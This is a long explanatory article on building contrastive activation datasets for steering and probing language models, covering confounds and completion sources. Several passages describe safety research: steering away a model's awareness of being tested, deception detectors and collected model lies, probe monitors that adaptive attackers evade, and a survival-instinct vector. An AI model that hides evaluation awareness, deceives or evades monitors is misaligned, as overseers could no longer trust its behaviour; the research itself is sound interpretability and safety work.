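# Building contrastive activation datasets from positive, negative and neutral prompts in large language models

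## What a contrastive activation dataset is

A contrastive activation dataset is a collection of activations recorded from a large language model as it processes contrasting groups of texts. Each activation is a vector, or list of numbers, that describes the model's internal state at one point in one text. One group of texts shows a behaviour the researcher wants, such as truthful answering, and another shows its opposite. Some datasets add a third group that shows neither. Researchers compare the groups to detect the behaviour or to steer the model. Detection means watching a running model for the numerical pattern that goes with the behaviour. Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs to change its output.

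The question "What is the capital of Australia?" followed by "Canberra" is an example of truthful answering, and the same question followed by "Sydney" is an example of untruthful answering. The question alone shows neither behaviour. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, call a prompt together with a completion a demonstration, and sort demonstrations into positive, negative and neutral. A positive and a negative demonstration form a contrast pair if they differ only in the behaviour, as far as the builder can manage.

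With two more questions of the same kind, the finished dataset looks like this. The numbers are imaginary, and so is the model.

| Label | Pair | Text fed to the model | Layer | Token position | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | What is the capital of Australia? Canberra | 14 | last token of the completion | (5, 2) |
| Negative | 1 | What is the capital of Australia? Sydney | 14 | last token of the completion | (2, 1) |
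| Neutral | 1 | What is the capital of Australia? | 14 | last token of the chat template | (3, 2) |
| Positive | 2 | What is the capital of Turkey? Ankara | 14 | last token of the completion | (1, 6) |
| Negative | 2 | What is the capital of Turkey? Istanbul | 14 | last token of the completion | (0, 6) |
| Neutral | 2 | What is the capital of Turkey? | 14 | last token of the chat template | (1, 5) |
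| Positive | 3 | What is the capital of Canada? Ottawa | 14 | last token of the completion | (6, 1) |
| Negative | 3 | What is the capital of Canada? Toronto | 14 | last token of the completion | (4, −1) |
| Neutral | 3 | What is the capital of Canada? | 14 | last token of the chat template | (4, 1) |

Real vectors are much longer. Each vector in GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, has 1,600 numbers. A researcher who records every layer also gets one row per layer, so these nine rows would become 288 for a model with 32 layers.

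### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts its text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Every layer has two parts: attention, which moves information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output, so the vector at any position is a running sum, known as the residual stream:

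$$x_l = x_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a_l$ is that layer's attention output, and $m_l$ is its MLP output. After the final layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

Steering works because of this additive form. A steering vector is one more term in the sum, and the later layers process it along with everything else. The additive form also makes "the activation at layer 14" ambiguous, because a researcher can record the whole sum, the MLP output alone, or the contribution of a single attention head, which are different vectors.

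Attention in these models is causal, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at the question mark after "Australia" is therefore identical whether "Canberra" or "Sydney" follows. The two texts in a pair produce identical activations until the first token where they differ, and only the last token's position can draw on the entire text.

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout, the chat template, which places the same tokens around every user message and before every reply. Llama 2 Chat's template encloses the question in instruction tags, while other templates put a speaker's name and a colon before each turn. When the template places tokens before the reply, the last token the model processes before answering belongs to the template, not the question, and is the same in every conversation. The neutral rows of the table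 come from that final token's position.

### The mean difference

The simplest summary of such a dataset is the average positive activation minus the average negative activation. For $n$ contrast pairs, with prompt $p_i$, positive completion $c_i^+$ and negative completion $c_i^-$, and with $h_l$ for the activation recorded at layer $l$, the mean difference is

$$v_l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_l(p_i, c_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_l(p_i, c_i^-)$$

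In the table, the positive vectors average (4, 3) and the negative ones average (2, 2), so the difference between the means is (2, 1). Subtracting within each pair first gives (3, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2), which also average (2, 1).

The formula doesn't depend on which positive is paired with which negative, but pairing still matters because it puts every subject into both averages. Both vectors for Turkey have a 6 in second place, far from the other vectors' values, presumably because the text is about Turkey. One vector is a positive and the other a negative, so the 6s cancel. Without the Istanbul row, the negatives average (3, 0) and the mean difference becomes (1, 3), which points mostly along whatever distinguishes Turkey from the other subjects.

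Pairing cancels only what the two halves share. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on constructing contrasts automatically, warns that positive and negative sets often differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and framing as well as in the concept, and that the resulting vector may encode those artifacts instead. Any such systematic difference is a confound, and even the toy dataset has one, because Canberra, Ankara and Ottawa are all less famous than the cities paired with them. The vector (2, 1) may stand for truth or for obscurity, and arithmetic on these rows can't determine which. Adding pairs like Paris and Lyon, where the true answer is the more famous city, would begin to separate the two.

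To steer, a researcher adds a multiple of the mean difference to the activations at layer $l$, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Other methods take something else from the same rows:

- A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, with weights fitted so that the score is high for positive rows and low for negative ones.
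- The first principal component of the pair differences is the single direction along which those differences vary most, once the researcher has flipped the sign of every other difference so that their shared direction counts as variation.
- A projection removes from an activation the part that lies along a chosen direction, $h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$, which turns the Toronto vector (4, −1) into (1.2, −2.4).

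These summaries can give different steering results. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) computed both a mean difference and a probe from 50 positive and 50 negative samples for each of 150 concepts, then used each as a steering vector on three small models. They counted an attempt as a success if the response showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. On Qwen3-1.7B, the mean difference succeeded in 18.7% of attempts and the probe in 10.7%. The probe did better on Gemma-2-2B (23.2% to 22.2%) and Llama-3.2-3B (18.4% to 16.1%). On two of the models, the probe vector needed roughly twenty times the strength to have a comparable effect. These rates pool attempts at every strength tried, including those too weak to bring out the concept and those strong enough to make the answer incoherent. The range that worked differed widely between concepts,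 so a low rate does not mean that most concepts could not be steered at any strength.

### Where the method came from

The method was developed in 2023, starting with a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran pairs such as "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the result back while the model processed unrelated text. This procedure, called Activation Addition, involves no training. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

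Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, independently developed a similar idea with far more data. They joined each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, to its true and false answers, giving 5,918 labelled texts. For each text, they recorded the output of every attention head at the last token of the answer, then fitted one probe per head. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out texts. Shifting the activations of the best heads in the direction associated with true answers raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. However, Qiu and colleagues later listed almost no gain for Llama 2 Chat 7B on the multiple-choice version of the benchmark, where it scored 37.01 with the method and 36.96 without it.

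In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues turned the practice into a general procedure in *Representation Engineering*, which consists of designing the texts, collecting their activations and fitting a linear model. By default, they collected activations at the last token of a template used to ask about the concept. Their linear model was usually the first principal component of the pair differences, which they called a reading vector. They found that 5 to 128 texts were typically enough, and cautioned that a good direction for reading a concept may not be good for controlling it.

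Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced averaging over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. (Later papers often cite the 2024 conference version, where the first author's name is Rimsky.) They objected that the single pair used in Activation Addition gives a noisy vector, which works for some behaviours and prompts but not others. Contrastive Activation Addition, or CAA, takes the mean difference in residual stream activations at the answer letter over a large set of two-option questions. Adding the hallucination vector to Llama 2 13B Chat raised the average probability of the hallucinated option from 0.54 to 0.78. But adding the vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic option, from 0.63 to 0.60, so the larger dataset did not make every behaviour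 steerable. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still builds its vectors with the CAA method, and looks for properties of the two sets of activations that are associated with successful steering.

Qiu and colleagues added the neutral set in May 2024 with spectral editing of activations (SEA), which requires a record of the model's default state to determine which directions to keep and which to prune. They also stated an assumption that much of the earlier work had left implicit, that the activations at the last token of each demonstration are "attributes summarising" the model's positive and negative behaviours. This is a lot to assume about a single vector, and a steering vector can be useful even if the assumption is false.

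### What the datasets serve for in 2026

Monitoring is the use closest to ordinary products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. A probe needs little extra computation because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. The best probes performed about as well as a separate language model prompted for the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The training data are labelled attacks and harmless traffic, including harmless requests that resemble attacks, rather than close pairs like Canberra and Sydney. The probes were weakest on inputs their training data didn't cover. Existing kinds of probe, trained on short inputs, did badly on long ones until the researchers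 changed the probe's design, and attackers who adapt to the monitor still get through.

Other groups use the datasets to study what a model represents. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories for 171 emotion words, with twelve stories on each of 100 topics per emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, then contrasted each emotion with the average of all the emotions rather than with an opposite. They used a separate set of emotionally neutral transcripts to remove variation unrelated to emotion. They used the same vectors to read emotion concepts in the model's activations and to steer the model. Steering with the "blissful" vector on the descriptions of some activities raised the model's preference for those activities by 212 points on the Elo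 scale, the rating system used in chess, while the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

A third use concerns evaluation awareness, a model's internal distinction between being tested and being in real use. Hua wrote in autumn 2025 that Anthropic's researchers had steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, using vectors that included some from contrast pairs presenting a scenario as fictional or real, and could make the model say less often that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses only 16 pairs and takes activations at the last token after applying the chat template. It uses the resulting direction at unit length as a probe and rescales it to the typical size of an activation for steering.

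Researchers can reuse the texts of such a dataset with a new model, but they must record the vectors again because every model has its own. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reused a set of 204 prompts from the year before and had to record new activations. The researchers also had to locate the right token to read separately for each model, because a fixed position often fell on a padding or end-of-text token.

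### The decisions a builder takes

*Persona Matters* (2026), a study of how steering a model's persona affects the writing and scoring of short answers, shows several of the choices in one compact pipeline. Roughly in order, a builder has to decide:

1. What the behaviour is, what counts as its opposite, and which prompts bring out the difference. *Persona Matters* covers seven traits. Each has one system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that encourages the trait and one that elicits its opposite, and both go with the same 20 questions.
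2. Who writes the completions. In the persona study the model generated them under the two system prompts, which makes them on-policy. "Canberra" and "Sydney" came from a person, so they are off-policy.
3. Whether to add a neutral set, and what neutral means: a prompt with no completion, the model's own default answer, or unrelated plain text. The mean difference can do without one. SEA cannot.
4. Which token position to read, or which positions to average over. The persona pipeline computes three versions (the mean over the prompt, the mean over the response, and the last token of the prompt) and the experiments use the mean over the response.
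5. Which layer and which component to record. The persona study computed vectors at every layer, then fixed one layer per model, about halfway up, for all traits.
6. How to test the dataset before relying on it. Sofroniew and colleagues began by reading, checking ten random stories for each of thirty emotions to see whether the emotion was there.
7. How much to claim for the vectors afterwards. A mean difference that reliably moves a model from "Sydney" to "Canberra" may have captured truthfulness, or only a preference for the less famous city.

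## Writing pairs of prompts that differ only in the behaviour

Most contrastive pairs use one of four formats. The table gives an example of each, with the capital of Australia as the topic and truthful answering as the behaviour.

| Format | Positive text | Negative text | The same in both | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options and a letter | What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra Answer: (B | What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra Answer: (A | Everything before the final letter | The letter, and the option it stands for |
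| Two full-text completions | What is the capital of Australia? It's Canberra. | What is the capital of Australia? It's Sydney. | The question | The whole completion, including its wording and length |
| Contrasting instructions | Answer truthfully. What is the capital of Australia? | Answer with a common mistake. What is the capital of Australia? | The question, and so the last token of the prompt | The instruction |
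| Two unpaired sets | What is the capital of Australia? Canberra | Who painted the Mona Lisa? Michelangelo | Only what the builder arranges | Everything else |

The two-option question, which Panickssery and colleagues used for CAA, gives the tightest control. One of their questions for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, asks whether the model agrees to a change that would make it use more slang. Option (A) is "Yes, I consent to this change" and option (B) is "No, I don't consent to this change". The positive text ends in A and the negative text in B, so the two differ by a single token.

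An answer letter can represent a behaviour only if the model connects it to the option it stands for. To check this, Panickssery and colleagues forced Llama 2 7B Chat to begin its answer with one of the two letters, then let it continue. The model usually justified the option it had been given. When the letter stood for the sycophantic option, it gave reasons for agreeing with the user, even on questions where it would normally disagree.

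Full-text completions are closer to what a chat model actually writes, but they let much more vary. "It's Canberra." and "It's Sydney." are well matched. "Canberra, which became the seat of government in 1927" and "Sydney" are not, and a dataset full of such pairs would contrast long answers with short ones. (Who wrote the completions matters too, since a model's own sentences differ from a person's.)

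Pairs of contrasting instructions may have no completion. The researcher then reads the activation at the last token of the prompt. This token is the same in both texts, so any difference in its activation must come from the earlier instruction. However, the difference reflects what the model was told to do, which it may not actually do. Panickssery and colleagues wrote paired system prompts of this kind, but they used them as an alternative to compare with steering vectors, not to create the vectors. For hallucination, one prompt tells the model that it hallucinates a lot, and the other that it is very accurate.

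In their list, the positive prompt for "Survival Instinct" tells the model that it does not care about survival. The steered outputs follow the same convention. In the published example, adding the survival vector made the model accept being unplugged. A dataset should therefore state which pole is positive, because the name of the behaviour may suggest the wrong one.

Unpaired sets are the easiest to collect, and for some purposes, such as distinguishing cyberattack requests from ordinary traffic, they may be the only data available. They also need the most care, because features unrelated to the behaviour cancel only if the builder has matched them on average across the two sets.

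### The letter confound

Even the two-option format has a systematic problem, because the model represents the tokens "A" and "B" differently whatever they stand for. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted their activations in two dimensions, the points could always be separated by letter. If a dataset captures the behaviour, the points should also separate by behaviour, but this split appeared only about a third of the way through the layers. For the refusal questions in Llama 2 7B Chat, it was absent at layer 9 and clear at layer 10.

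How much of the letter ends up in the mean difference depends on how often the behaviour's answer is (A). Let $b$ be the part of a pair's difference that comes from the behaviour, and let $L$ be the activation for "A" minus the activation for "B" with everything else equal. A pair whose positive text ends in A has the difference $b + L$. A pair whose positive text ends in B has the difference $b - L$. If the first kind makes up a fraction $p$ of the dataset, the mean difference is

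$$p(b + L) + (1-p)(b - L) = b + (2p-1)L$$

When $p = 0.7$, $L$ is multiplied by 0.4. If $L$ is three times as long as $b$, the letter's contribution is 1.2 times as long as the behaviour's, so the "behaviour vector" mostly encodes a preference for answering A.

Suppose the model has only two dimensions, with $b = (1, 0)$ for the behaviour and $L = (0, 3)$ for the letter. If seven of ten pairs have the difference (1, 3) and three have (1, −3), the mean difference is (1, 1.2). With five of each, the mean is (1, 0), which is exactly $b$. Balancing removes the letter from the mean but not from the individual differences, which are still (1, 3) or (1, −3) and have a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with $b$.

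This matters for any method that uses more than the average of the pair differences. In this example, the first principal component of the differences is the letter direction, even though the data are perfectly balanced. To avoid this, a builder can ask every question twice, with the options swapped, and average each question's two differences before computing principal components. Each question then contributes (1, 0).

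Balancing the letters exactly is better than assigning them by coin toss, because a random split is rarely even. For $n$ pairs, the typical size of $2p - 1$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 16 pairs that is 0.25, so a letter difference three times as long as the behaviour difference would contribute about 0.75 of the behaviour difference's length. With 250 pairs it would contribute about 0.19. In small datasets, each letter should therefore label exactly half of the positive answers.

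The formula also assumes that the effects of the behaviour and the letter add together, with the same $b$ in every pair, but this doesn't seem to hold in real models. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested CAA on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They balanced the positive answers between A and B, and between "Yes" and "No" where those were the options, but the resulting vectors still worked better towards some answers than others. On one corrigibility dataset, the model was easier to steer when the positive answer was B, while on a dataset about self-awareness it was easier when the answer was A. In some datasets, the letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation between questions, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

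Tan and colleagues point out that further balancing can't fix this, since they had already balanced their data. One possible reason is that the model represents the behaviour differently depending on the letter that expresses it. The mean would then fall between two directions and match neither.

The same arithmetic applies to unpaired sets, with any label in place of the letter. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where the two groups are a model's successes and failures at judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If most failures are on one class of item, the difference between the groups is largely the difference between "entailment" and "contradiction". For example, if entailment makes up 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures, the vector contains 0.7 of the full difference between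 the labels, and adding it may just push the model towards one answer. Using the first principal component did not help, and accuracy on entailment fell to 44.2%.

The paper lists three possible remedies. A builder can balance both groups by class, remove from the vector the directions that the model uses to produce the answer words, or swap the labels in the templates so that the same logical structure appears under both labels.

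### Matching and randomising everything else

Letters are easy to count. For the other confounds that *AutoLexSteer* warns of, and for topic, a builder can either match the property, making it equal within each pair, or randomise it, letting it vary independently of the label. Here is how each could enter a dataset of true and false answers, and what to do about it.

| Confound | How it gets in | To match it | To randomise it |
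|---|---|---|---|
| Length | True answers come with an explanation and false ones don't | Give both completions the same number of tokens, or limit the gap | Add an explanation to a random half of each set |
| Syntax | "The capital is Canberra" against "Sydney, of course" | Put both cities into the same sentence | Draw the sentence pattern separately for every text |
| Shared words | "Sydney" appears only in false answers | Use every answer once as a positive and once as a negative | Draw answers from a large pool, so that no word marks one set |
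| Topic | True texts are about geography, false ones about painting | Ask each question once on each side | Assign topics to the two sets at random |
| Answer format | The true answer is always "Yes" | Use the same format on both sides | Reword a random half of the questions so that the true answer is "No" |
| Task framing | One side asks for a quiz answer, the other for a story | Make the same request on both sides | Draw the framing without looking at the label |

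The remedy for shared words also separates truth from the fame of the cities, which a single pair with Canberra and Sydney cannot do. A second pair asks "What is the capital of New South Wales?", with "Sydney" as the positive answer and "Canberra" as the negative one, so each city appears once as a true answer and once as a false one. Averaging the differences over both pairs then cancels whatever the model represents about the cities themselves, as long as that representation is the same under both questions.

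Matching is stronger than randomising because it controls a property in every pair, while randomising balances it only on average and leaves a difference that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number of pairs $n$. But builders can match only the properties they think of, and matching can also make a dataset narrow. If every completion is a one-word city name, the pairs are very clean, but there is little reason to expect the vector to work on a paragraph about medicine. A reasonable compromise is to use the same sentence pattern for both texts in a pair and different patterns for different pairs.

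Some confounds are hard to spot because they closely resemble the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues print two hallucination questions, both about the role of a map from *Harry Potter* in the First World War. In each, the hallucinated option accepts the question's false premise and the factual option rejects it. A vector built only from questions like these might represent agreement rather than hallucination. Adding questions about real events, where the false answer denies a true premise, would help to distinguish the two.

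*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses templates to build 50 prompt pairs for each of five traits and prints one example per trait. For formality, the positive prompt is "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" and the negative is "Text a friend about how the quarter went". These prompts differ in formality, but also in medium (email or text message), reader (presumably a business contact or a friend), task (summarising results or chatting about them) and the register of the request itself. The only word they share is "a". The mean difference in activations could just as easily be a direction for office correspondence as one for formality.

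A tighter version would be "Write a formal email to a colleague about the last quarter" and "Write a casual email to a colleague about the last quarter". Only one word changes, and it comes early, so both prompts end with the same token.

The truthfulness pair is more doubtful. The positive prompt is "Provide an accurate factual summary of this event" and the negative is "Make up plausible-sounding details about this event". These are different tasks, because the first is to condense facts and the second is to elaborate, which is close to writing fiction. A model that invents details because the user asked for them isn't deceiving anyone, so the contrast may have more to do with creative writing than with dishonesty. Neither prompt names an event, so the model has nothing to summarise accurately. The Canberra and Sydney pairs avoid these problems but cover only short factual answers.

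The sentiment pair in the same list is much better. One prompt asks for an enthusiastic review of a product "you loved" and the other asks for a negative review of a product "you disliked", so the genre and the task stay fixed.

Venkatesh and Kurapath used an automatic classifier to measure formality and found that their vectors moved outputs in the intended direction. But a vector for office correspondence would presumably also raise the formality score, so successful steering can't show that the pairs differed only in formality. Their main result is that many different vectors can steer a model equally well, and they warn against concluding that a vector represents a concept just because it steers the model.

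### How much better prompts help

All this care would be wasted if the form of the prompt made no difference, and there is some evidence that parts of it don't. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of presenting the same questions. The test covered 36 behaviours, from narcissism to interest in music, and used Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. Each dataset consisted of questions with two possible answers. Braun varied three things:

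- whether the text ends with the answer already filled in, as in CAA;
- whether an instruction at the start encourages or discourages the behaviour;
- whether five worked examples of the behaviour, or of its opposite, come before the question.

Three such choices give eight combinations, but the one with none of the three is useless because the positive and negative texts would be identical. Braun read the activation at the answer token when the answer was filled in, and at the last token of the prompt otherwise. Braun built each vector from 250 pairs at layer 13 and tested it on 500 other questions, always in the same plain format.

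For a given behaviour, different prompt types produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07, almost a right angle, to 0.86. The highest similarities, from 0.61 to 0.86, were among the three types that combine a filled-in answer with an instruction, examples, or both. Types with a filled-in answer differed most from types without one. Braun suggests this is because the model is about to produce an answer at the last token of the prompt, while at the answer token it is predicting what comes after it.

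The seven types of vector performed similarly. Averaged over the behaviours, all of them moved the model towards the intended answer, and none was consistently the best. They were also unreliable. On between 29% and 43% of test questions, depending on the type, the vector made the intended answer less likely relative to the other.

The choice of behaviour mattered far more than the type of prompt. Braun measured effects in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, the average gain for the intended answer was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on the prompt type. A gain of 2.12 multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about eight. Even so, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions. For the six hardest behaviours, this happened on around half of the questions, and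 the average effect was negative with some prompt types. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one type of prompt was usually hard with the others, and for many pairs of types the correlation across behaviours was above 0.8. Agreement on individual questions was much less consistent, and the type that used only the five examples correlated negatively with many of the others.

Braun decided in advance how to interpret each outcome. If more elaborate prompts had produced more reliable vectors, poor prompts would have been the problem. All seven prompt types succeeded and failed on roughly the same behaviours, so Braun concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour. Changing the prompt can shift the direction a little, but it can't produce a reliable vector for a behaviour that the model doesn't separate clearly from its opposite.

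That conclusion seems right for the text around a question. It is less clear that it extends to the pairs themselves, because all seven types used the same questions and answers. If a dataset's questions don't separate narcissism from confidence, adding an instruction or five more examples of the same sort won't fix that. The test was also limited to two-option answers, one layer and one fairly old model. Polishing the instruction will probably bring little, but it may still help to work on what the positive and negative answers have in common.

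The one clear advantage of instructions was that they required fewer pairs. With the plain CAA format, most behaviours needed about 150 pairs before the vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. With instructions and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough for most behaviours. Braun takes this as a sign that instructions bring out the behaviour more consistently, but repeated wording may also contribute. For each behaviour, Braun used one encouraging and one discouraging instruction in every pair. Any difference in their wording is therefore perfectly aligned with the label, like a letter confound with $p = 1$, and makes the activation differences more similar across pairs even if the instructions do not bring out the behaviour consistently. Writing ten versions of each instruction would help to separate the two explanations.

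### Building contrasts automatically

Writing hundreds of matched pairs by hand is slow, and it isn't obvious what to write when the target, such as the word "bank", has no natural opposite. *AutoLexSteer*, from September 2026, automates the work for such targets with a format based on the word-guessing game Hangman. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", it uses a positive prompt that asks the model to guess a word from the clues *money, finance, teller, account*, and a negative prompt with the clues *money, finance, bonds, reserve*. The shared clues keep both prompts on the same topic, and the remaining clues point to one word or the other.

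The procedure starts from a target word and looks up related words in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picks the ones that belong to the same field, aren't synonyms, and could plausibly be confused with the target. For each pair of words it then writes 500 pairs of clue lists, which pass through four filters:

1. A set of fixed rules rejects lists that contain either word, a variant of it or a near-synonym, as well as empty clues such as "thing". It also rejects pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens.
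2. GPT-4o checks each pair again, asking among other things whether the shared clues fit both words and whether the two lists are similar in style and difficulty.
3. A probe tries to tell positive from negative lists by the activation at the last token of the prompt. The filter drops pairs if the probe's score (the chance that it ranks a random positive above a random negative) is under 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing.
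4. The last filter merges pairs whose positive lists are nearly the same.

About 130 of the 500 pairs remain after filtering, and the steering vector is their mean difference. The first two filters amount to automatic matching for length, shared words, topic and style. The third selects contrasts that the model already represents, and it mattered most. Removing it lowered the main steering score on Llama 3.1 8B from 1.28 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 2, while removing any one of the others left the score between 1.11 and 1.26. This fits fairly well with Braun's conclusion that careful wording helps somewhat but a clear separation inside the model helps more.

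The researchers tested the vectors for 15 target words on unfinished sentences, with GPT-4o as the judge. The average score was 1.28 on sentences that already called for the target word. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selection procedure kept only sentences that produced the intended word in at least three of five samples. A harder test used sentences that called for the related word, such as one about the government moving public reserves. The average score on these was 0.66, between no shift and a partial one. On unrelated sentences it was 0.18, so the vectors had little effect on other text. A simpler vector, made by subtracting the two words' input embeddings (the vectors a model starts from before its first layer), scored 0.21 on the harder test and reduced fluency far more. Concrete words such as "clinic" generally did better than abstract ones such as "ambiguity".

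The results also show that a very tight contrast can produce a vector that works only in a narrow set of cases. A vector built to turn "treasury" into "bank" worked on sentences about treasuries, but steered the model to some other word when it was about to write "lender". Vectors built for the same target from different related words had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Averaging five of these vectors, each built from a carefully matched contrast, raised the score on the harder test to 0.79, and the averaged vector scored 0.59 on related words not used to build it.

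A smaller experiment applied the same method to behaviours, with related words that the researchers chose by hand. For honesty, the words were "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep". The prompts contained claims that the model should correct, and the table also shows how often the vector produced unwarranted disagreement. A second behaviour, refusing harmful requests, showed a similar pattern.

| Llama 3.1 8B, scores from 0 to 2 | Honest answers where needed | Disagreement where not needed |
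|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| CAA | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| *AutoLexSteer* | 1.54 | 0.30 |

The clue lists beat the two-option questions on both counts, which is surprising because they only evoke the word "honest" or a word like "sycophantic", without showing a model being honest or dishonest. The researchers call the result preliminary, and two behaviours on one model are too few to show that evoking a behaviour's name is generally better than showing the behaviour. But the result does suggest that the two-option format, despite its control over wording, captures something that also affects how the model responds to unrelated requests.

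## Completions written by the model or by someone else

The terms on-policy and off-policy come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which a learner picks its next action. For a language model, each action is a token. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of training methods, calls text on-policy if it was sampled from the current model, and off-policy if it came from a person, a stronger model or even an earlier version of the same model. The word "Sydney" in the examples so far is off-policy because a person typed it, but it would be on-policy if the model had generated it.

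A model's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens so far. If a researcher saves a model's answer and later feeds it back in the same context, the model therefore produces the same vectors as it produced while writing it, apart from rounding. The source of the completions matters because it determines which texts end up in the dataset.

Suppose a model would almost always answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, but the dataset builder forces the answer "Sydney" on it. The activations just before the answer are those of a model about to name the right city. The activations after it may represent that the answer is false, or only that the text was unlikely. Neither set captures the state of a model about to lie, because the model is reading the behaviour rather than producing it. If the model generates "Sydney" itself, the activations before the answer are the ones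 that led to it.

Activations from forced completions can separate perfectly by label even if they reflect only how the model reads the text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a hypothetical feature that distinguishes true from false statements whether or not the model produced them. This feature would separate every "Canberra" completion from every "Sydney" completion. It would presumably also respond when the model reads a user's mistake or quotes a character in a novel, and it would miss a deception that uses only true statements.

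Some direct evidence suggests that on-policy text carries more information about the model. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Part of its training is to predict the tokens before or after the point where an activation was recorded. On web pages, it can often predict the continuation from the preceding text without learning much about the studied model. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), replacing the web pages with the studied model's own reasoning raised the oracle's benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.274, on a scale adjusted for chance. The gain is small, and the replacement changed the genre of the text as well as its author.

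### Four sources

Builders get their completions in four ways, which differ in cost and in what tends to go wrong.

| Source | How "Sydney" gets into the dataset | Cost | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural on-policy | Ask the plain question many times and keep the wrong answers | High if the behaviour is rare | Few examples, and a wrong answer may be an honest mistake |
| On-policy under an incentive | The user insists that it's Sydney, and the model sometimes gives in | Moderate, since scenarios and labels both take work | The pressure appears mostly on one side, and people disagree about the labels |
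| On-policy under an instruction | A system prompt tells the model to give a common wrong answer | Low | The instruction gives the label away, and the model may only be playing a part |
| Off-policy | A person, another model or a template writes it | Lowest, and the texts work with any model | The studied model might never write such a text |

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected natural falsehoods from models developed in China, which sometimes repeat their government's position on politically sensitive topics. They asked a model 90 questions 25 times each, for 2,250 answers a round, and repeated the round until they had at least 100 truthful and 100 deceptive answers. A judge model without the same censorship scored every answer from 0 to 100, and they kept only those above 90 or below 10. The models show this behaviour fairly readily, but if a model lies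 only once in 1,000 answers, collecting 250 lies takes about 250,000 answers, all of which need a label.

To collect falsehoods told under an incentive, the same researchers used multiple-choice exam questions. They asked each question ten times without pressure and kept it only if the model chose the same letter every time, which they took as its belief. Then they added a hint pointing to a different answer and sampled the hinted prompt up to 16 times. For between 197 and 601 questions per model, they obtained one answer that matched the belief and one that matched the hint. Both answers have exactly the same prompt, so the prompt can't be used to tell them apart. Hollinsworth and colleagues used these pairs to test detectors, but they would also make good contrast pairs.

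A dataset can combine completions from the model with text from another source. In *VSPO* (2026), a method that uses steering vectors during training, the studied model answers first and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrites the answers in two opposite directions. Because Claude rewrites both halves, its style should mostly cancel in the mean difference. If it rewrote only the negative half, the vector would also contain the differences between Claude's prose and the smaller model's. Pairing the model's own true answers with false ones written by a person causes the same problem.

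### How an instruction gives the label away

Researchers usually use instructions to get on-policy examples of traits that a model seldom shows, such as malice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a typical pipeline. As in *Persona Matters*, the studied model answers under two opposed system prompts, here one aligned and one malicious, and the researchers average its activations over each answer. They then fit a probe to the two groups and steer the model with the probe's direction.

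Many dataset builders would filter the answers before recording any activations, because a model told to misbehave doesn't always do so. They would use a judge model to discard answers that don't show the behavior specified in the system prompt.

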